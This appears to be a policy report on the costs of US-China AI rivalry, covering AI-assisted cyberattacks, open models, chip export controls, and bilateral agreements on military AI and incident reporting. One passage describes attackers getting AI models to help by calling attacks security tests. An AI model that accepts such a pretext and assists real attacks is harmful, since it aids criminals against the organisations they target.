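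This count excludes the mid-November outages at Microsoft, airlines, banks and the National Security Agency. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking them to ARTEX, although the FBI published its first warning about the tool in the same week. AI may have contributed indirectly. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to repair software flaws, many of which AI had helped to find.

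State espionage would go on without an AI race. In 2015, long before AI agents could help, the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of about 22 million people. AI increases the volume of attacks, because an agency that can attack hundreds of organisations with little effort will pursue targets it once ignored. This harm clearly falls on others. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover only attacks by states, and the thieves in South Korea would still have had their tools.

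### Where attackers get their models

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to free hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's models without permission. If these are so easy to get because states are competing, that competition is also responsible for some of the criminals' attacks.

The FBI says Chinese models are the most common in the attackers' copies of ARTEX that investigators have examined. Most of the attackers used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and fairly cheap, and which apparently help anyone who describes an attack as a security test. Hackers tricked Claude with a similar story in 2025, but Anthropic ran Claude on computers it controlled, so it could watch the hackers and ban their accounts. Nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded open model privately.

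Companies have good commercial reasons to release open models, which attract developers and let a newcomer win users from better-known rivals. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France both released open models in 2023, when neither was acting for a government in a race with China. Chinese companies also compete fiercely on price with one another.

Rivalry between states has added to the supply of open models. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's strategy, supports them partly because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". The Chinese government also promotes them, and American limits on chip exports have given Chinese laboratories another reason to make models that need little computing power. Rivalry probably brought cheap, capable open models sooner and in greater numbers, but most of these models would have appeared eventually.

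David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. If rivalry made these models spread even a year earlier, attackers gained a year in which many organisations had no good defence. No one has measured how much rivalry sped up the models' spread.

Rivalry also contributes to illicit resale, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China and people there who want them turn to resellers. Hackers have another reason to use resellers, which hide them from the companies that could ban them. But the stolen keys that Amazon found are ordinary theft, since criminals would steal access to expensive computers even if there were only one AI power.

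As far as anyone has shown, competition between states also had little to do with the creation of ARTEX. Its developer described it as a project for learning and research, denied responsibility for the crimes, and withdrew the program on 8 October. By then others had copied it. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and there were probably many more behind firewalls. Mutual restraint between governments would have made little difference unless it had begun before the program's release.

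### Controls on chips

Export controls are the clearest example of a cost of rivalry between states. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell below the limits, and the government changed the limits to cover them. In April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government later allowed sales of the H20, and then of the stronger H200, in return for a share of the revenue.

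A Chinese company can use chips that never enter China by renting time on them in a data centre abroad, sending in its data and receiving a trained model. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

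The effect on Chinese laboratories could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. This forecast comes from a company with an interest in looser rules, and the rule is only two weeks old. But the forecast fits earlier experience. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company.

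Smugglers can also evade controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Smuggling reduces the controls' effect on China, while the American companies that obey the rules still lose the sales.

These controls easily pass the first test, because the United States would have had no reason to adopt them without a rival. But the rivalry extends beyond AI. When the government introduced the controls, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it justified them by citing China's military and domestic surveillance. The United States might therefore keep them even if a treaty slowed AI.

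Much of the harm falls on others, including the owners of data centres in third countries and everyone who would have used the delayed models. Supporters of the controls see the delay as a benefit because it gives American companies more time, which they could use for safety work. The controls might also reduce harm from hackers, probably unintentionally, by leaving them with fewer good Chinese open models to use.

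### Retaliation and duplicated factories

China has responded with its own controls. On 2 December 2024, the United States added limits on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. The US Geological Survey had estimated a few weeks earlier that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. The actual cost was probably lower because some buyers could get the metals through other countries and China later suspended the ban.

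The exchange in 2025 was quicker and more dangerous. At the end of September the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths, which go into motors, magnets and chipmaking machines. A day later President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within about a month both governments had suspended these measures, partly because each had found that it could hurt the other badly.

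Neither episode was only about AI, and the second was part of a general trade war. But they show how a step meant to slow a rival's AI can damage unrelated industries, for example by leaving carmakers unable to buy magnets.

Rivalry also leads countries to pay for factories that they might otherwise share. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise domestic chip production. In 2024 China created its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). If a third of this money went to duplicating factories that already existed elsewhere, the waste would be about $29 billion.

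The true share could be much higher or lower. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a second source is insurance against an earthquake or a war there. New factories also add supply when chips are scarce, and Congress passed the CHIPS Act partly because of shortages during the pandemic. Some of the subsidies would have made sense without any AI race, whereas all the spending in the contest for $100 billion at the start of this report was wasted.

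### Why dearer phones say little about states

AI has made memory chips scarce. The market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Supply agreements and fixed orders for AI now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects phone makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, so the shortage will affect the poorest buyers most.

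The evidence for counting this as a cost of the race with China is weak. The orders come mainly from companies that want to sell AI services, and those companies would compete with each other for customers even if China had no AI industry. Export controls may have lowered demand for memory by keeping some Chinese data centres small, but they may also have lowered supply by making it harder for Chinese memory makers to buy equipment. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

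A higher price is also mostly a transfer. If a buyer pays $100 more for the memory in a phone, the memory maker receives much of that $100, so the two together lose much less than the buyer does. The net loss comes from the phones people no longer buy and the work they can't do without them.

### Costs beside benefits

The table compares each harm with the floor for severe harm, roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

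| Harm | Documented or estimated size | Severe? | Part played by AI rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-range drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine** | 577 killed in 2025 | Yes | Sped up the technology; pilots steered most of the drones |
| **AI-assisted targeting in Gaza** | Deaths from errors unknown; perhaps 3,700 people wrongly marked | Very probably | Little or none |
| **Cyberattacks with AI agents** | Hundreds of organisations targeted; data on 67,000 people taken in South Korea | Not on present evidence | Some espionage; probably an earlier supply of cheap models |
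| **Chip controls and retaliation** | $4.5 billion for Nvidia in one quarter; up to $3.4 billion from a metals ban | In money only | Large |
| **Duplicated chip factories** | About $29 billion if a third of the subsidies were wasted | In money only | Moderate |
| **Memory shortage** | Phone prices up about 29% | In money only | Small or unknown |

The costs most strongly linked to a race between states over AI are thus mainly financial, while the largest harms to people have the weakest links to it. Nvidia's charge is well above $1 billion, but the company remained very profitable, and few people would call the charge a catastrophe. The cyber entry is the least certain because victims often hide attacks and espionage may do its main damage years later, for example if stolen designs help an enemy in a war.

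AI has also brought benefits, because the same AI that finds a weakness for an attacker can find it for the owner. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by early November, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC later reported more attacks, which is compatible with this because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses.

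A repaired flaw protects every organisation that installs the update, including those in rival countries. OpenAI and Anthropic's warning about cryptography may also turn out to help defenders. But a hospital with old computers and no security staff may not install updates, leaving it with the same defences as before against faster attackers.

Cheap open models help far more people than they harm, and many of the people they help couldn't afford an American company's best model. Guidance software has helped Ukraine resist an invasion by a larger country, which most Ukrainians would count as a large benefit. But Russia has gained from the same technology, and has used drones to make daily life extremely dangerous in cities near the front.

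The first test also applies to the benefits. Software companies would use AI to find flaws even if there were only one AI power, because their customers want secure products. Competition between states accounts only for the improvements that came sooner or went further because of it. When we apply this standard to both costs and benefits, the measurable effects of the race are much smaller than the effects of AI as a whole, and the figures are too rough to show whether the total is positive or negative.

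### The wars that have not happened

No great powers have gone to war over AI. Neither the United States nor China is known to have bombed or sabotaged the other's data centres to stop it from building a more capable system. There is no public record of a flash war between automated forces, or of an AI-assisted biological attack that caused mass death. These harms would make the race negative-sum beyond reasonable doubt, and they account for most of the danger that Brundage and others describe.

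The absence of a great-power war over AI is evidence against the view that one was very likely by now, and it fits Mueller's view that deterrence works about as well over AI as over other disputes. It is much weaker evidence about moderate risks. If AI rivalry had brought a 10% chance of a great-power war in each of the four years from 2023 to 2026, there would still have been a 66% chance of getting through all four without one. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 92%. Four years without such a war are therefore weak evidence on whether the rivalry is fairly safe or far too dangerous to continue for decades.

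## Agreements between rival states on AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have made a few agreements meant to lower the danger from their rivalry over AI, but none of them slows AI development. They cover human control of nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, human involvement in major military operations.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

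The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

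Little followed for almost two years. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The US proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

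After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a dialogue on AI, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese version of the announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both but uses the term AI.

On 10 November Bessent said that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed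 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's official account is vaguer. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), but in Shenzhen he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The evidence for the military understanding is therefore mainly one American official's description of it.

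It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as scheduled for that month in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place or published any result. Officials may have met privately, or counted the leaders' own conversation as the next round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

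### What the promises cover

| Agreement | What each side undertook | How the other side could discover a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons (November 2024)** | To keep the decision to use them under human control | Through a spy, a defector or a disaster |
| **Dialogue (September 2026)** | To discuss risks and benefits, next by November | Easily, because nobody would turn up |
| **Incident channel (September 2026)** | To set up a channel; no published duty to use it | Only if news of an incident got out another way |
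| **Major military operations (November 2026, by Bessent's account)** | To launch none without a human involved | Hardly at all from outside |

The published terms of these agreements give no one the right to inspect and set no penalty for a breach. Lonergan therefore classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

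The nuclear promise is probably the most durable of the four and doesn't depend on inspections, because neither government has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever its rival does. But it allows software to sort the warnings, rank the targets and draft the options, and a president with ten minutes to choose among those options would still formally be in control.

In a single interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, as the makers of Ukraine's Saker Scout said their drone had done. Under the third, a general could approve an operation once and then send ten thousand such drones.

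"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers even the Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each name on a target list. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

This promise will be harder to keep than the nuclear one. If one side's air defences fire within seconds and the other's wait two minutes for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose its aircraft. Each government then has a reason to remove the officer, and would have a stronger one if it suspected its rival already had.

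Restraint lasts in repeated games when both sides fear the same danger, can detect cheating in time and can respond to it credibly. The first condition is partly met. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, and both governments have now endorsed human control. But Lonergan quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins", and points out that the Chinese leadership worries about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's own security, a fear Washington doesn't share.

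The military understanding lacks both a way to detect breaches and a credible response to them. The obvious American response would be tighter limits on chips, but the United States tightened those limits anyway, with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said that the competition would not affect the military understanding. That protects the understanding from trade disputes, but it also means that China gets no relief from the chip limits for keeping its word, so the limits give it no reason to do so.

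### Telling a rival about an accident

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), citing CNN, describes the kind of event that might call for an incident channel. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis.

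The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Neither government has linked the case to the agreement, although CNN published its report two days before the New York talks. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence for keeping people involved, because a person caught the mistake. A channel to Beijing would have prevented the boarding only if the Americans had first used it to ask about the ship, and armed forces rarely warn a ship before seizing it.

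The channel could be more useful after a mistake like the accidental escalations in Payne's games, when a quick explanation would help. But a state that had attacked on purpose could give the same explanation. To be believed, a state might have to hand over records of what its system did, which would show the rival how the system works.

The United States and China have not publicly settled the basic terms of their channel for AI alerts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu, a central dispute is over who decides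 that an event seriously threatens national security.

The most demanding version is in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television. It proposes that China and the United States first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) likewise describes agreement on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents, as an aim of the talks.

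Whether a state would report incidents honestly depends on how much sending a warning harms it. Suppose each of two countries has one reportable incident a year. A warning benefits the receiver by 3 units and harms the sender by 1, through embarrassment and leaked detail, so honest reporting leaves each country 2 units better off every year. A country that hides an incident avoids the 1-unit harm. If the other finds out, both stop reporting, and the country that hid the incident loses 10 units over the next five years. Hiding therefore benefits a country only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If a warning harms the sender by 2 units instead, hiding benefits it whenever that chance is below 40%.

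Such a channel is therefore most likely to work for commercial systems, whose failures often become public anyway and reveal few military secrets, and least likely to work for weapons, where mistakes could do the most harm. The record of the two countries' older hotlines is also discouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the US defence secretary's request for a call with the Chinese defence minister.

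### The United Nations and the summits

Most governments want rules that cover more than two countries. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. The group's recent drafts would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used within the laws of war and limit the rest, for example by restricting where and for how long they may operate.

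UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but as of December 2026 there is none. The expert group discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was asked only to work out elements of a possible agreement before the convention's members met in November 2026. The group also decides by consensus, so a single state can block it. Russia has long held that existing law is enough. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which more than 150 countries supported. The United States had voted for a similar resolution the year before.

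China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Under its proposal, a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, runs without any human intervention, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so the ban would require China to give up almost nothing.

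Voluntary declarations have done no better at bringing the two main rivals together:

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Call to action on military AI, The Hague (2023)** | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **US political declaration on military AI (2023)** | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| **Blueprint on military AI, Seoul (2024)** | Endorsed | Declined |
| **Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris (2025)** | Declined | Signed |
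| **Military AI summit, A Coruña (2026)** | Declined | Declined |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments there as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. That fear doesn't fully explain the refusals, because the declarations are not binding and signing would have restricted a country very little. Domestic politics and dislike of rivals' initiatives probably mattered too.

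The Shenzhen summit on 19 November between Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, didn't fill the gap. The leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Reuters reports that Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the lack of binding limits has a deeper cause than bad relations. How easy a technology is to control, they say, depends on whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how far it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

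Arms agreements are harder to verify when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, or when inspections would expose other military secrets. States can usually cope with one of these problems. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, but a country has only a few enrichment plants, and inspectors can watch those closely without learning much about its tanks or its air force. AI poses both problems. The same model might plan a supermarket's deliveries or an army's supplies, and the same data centre might serve both, so inspecting it could expose unrelated military work.

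Inspectors would have to read the prompts to learn what the model was for, and the prompts would reveal the army's plans, its weak points and perhaps its targets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a dead zone for arms control, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much for a state to accept. This problem would remain even if both governments wanted a limit.

One proposed alternative is a cartel in which the leading countries and the companies that build advanced AI would jointly control access to it. Companies have to belong because they hold the models, the staff and much of the knowledge. Members would have to keep advanced AI, and perhaps the means to build it, from outsiders, but would not have to prove to each other what their own AI was for. Limits on access are easier to check than limits on purpose because a sale or a public release leaves traces.

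Members of an AI cartel would have good reasons to cooperate. A terrorist with a capable model threatens both the United States and China, and companies can charge more when they have fewer competitors. The cartel could also offer outsiders safe access to AI if they agreed not to build their own systems, a bargain similar to the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Each member of an AI cartel would gain by quietly supplying a customer whom the others had refused, which is how many commercial cartels fail. Cheap open models are already on computers around the world, and no cartel can recall them. The United States would also have to treat China as a partner in controlling AI while denying it the best chips. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to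 be the main channel for governing AI. Countries outside a cartel would probably see it as two powers protecting their own companies. Even a successful cartel would leave its members free to race each other.

### What chips could reveal

The dead zone is less of an obstacle if inspectors can count chips instead of uses. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for states to use this to enforce limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was working on, and the chip's owner would keep a log of how each model was trained. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their records matched the log. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

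Suppose two countries ban training runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would occupy about 32,000 of them for 90 days. In a country with a million registered chips, that is 3.2% of the total. Inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one used in the run. They would see training records but would not need access to military plans.

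A site with 32,000 such chips would also draw around 45 megawatts, as much as a small town, so satellite images and electricity records would help inspectors find an undeclared one. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip was by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Its owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

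These checks have large gaps:

- **Unregistered chips.** If a country smuggled or secretly made 32,000 chips, random checks of the other million would find nothing.
- **Better chips and methods.** With chips five times as fast, the same run would need about 6,400 of them, and 100 checks would catch it only 47% of the time. A more efficient training method could keep a dangerous model below the limit altogether.
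- **Small systems.** The software that steers a drone to its target needs far too little computing power to show up.
- **Use after training.** Someone who stole or copied a finished model could run it on far fewer chips than its training required.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle to monitoring chips than engineering is. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor". Each country would be unlikely to trust a monitoring device designed in the other. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, as Chinese companies try to build their own chips. A scheme that covered only American chips would therefore miss a growing share of China's computing power.

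Chip records could show whether a company had trained a larger model than it was allowed to, so they could help verify a pause or speed limit of the kind AI companies have proposed. Washington and Beijing have so far made promises about human control instead, which are harder to check. Records from training chips can't show whether an officer approved a missile launch. A tamper-proof log inside the command system could, but it would also show a rival how that system works.

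### Whether talking is worth it

The record so far fits the expectation that rival states will reach only narrow agreements. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The United States and China have agreed where neither gives up much, and have left chip controls out of the talks. Such agreements can still be useful. Officials who already know whom to call and have agreed on what counts as a loss of control can save hours in a crisis when they have little time to act.

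Sceptics who expect no real agreement can point to the same record. Aschenbrenner expects any treaty on superintelligence to be unstable, and Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies even to slower technologies. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. If both governments are that reluctant to accept anything that would really constrain them, they are in what Downs and colleagues call deadlock. The sceptics have the better case on binding limits, but they are less convincing on small practical arrangements, which don't require either side to trust the other with its security.

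Many American hawks on China take a more hostile view, that talks mainly give a rival time. China would talk about safety, win a delay in export controls and use it to catch up. Some in China suspect instead that the United States talks about safety to preserve its own lead. Neither outcome has happened yet. The United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and according to Huxiu, China kept talking even after American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies in September of copying American models.

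Talks give a rival time only if they make the other side slow down or delay something it would otherwise have done. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, so a rival would have little to exploit. The objection would be much stronger against a pause, because one side would stop training and the other might not. Much would then depend on whether inspectors could count China's domestically made chips as reliably as American ones.
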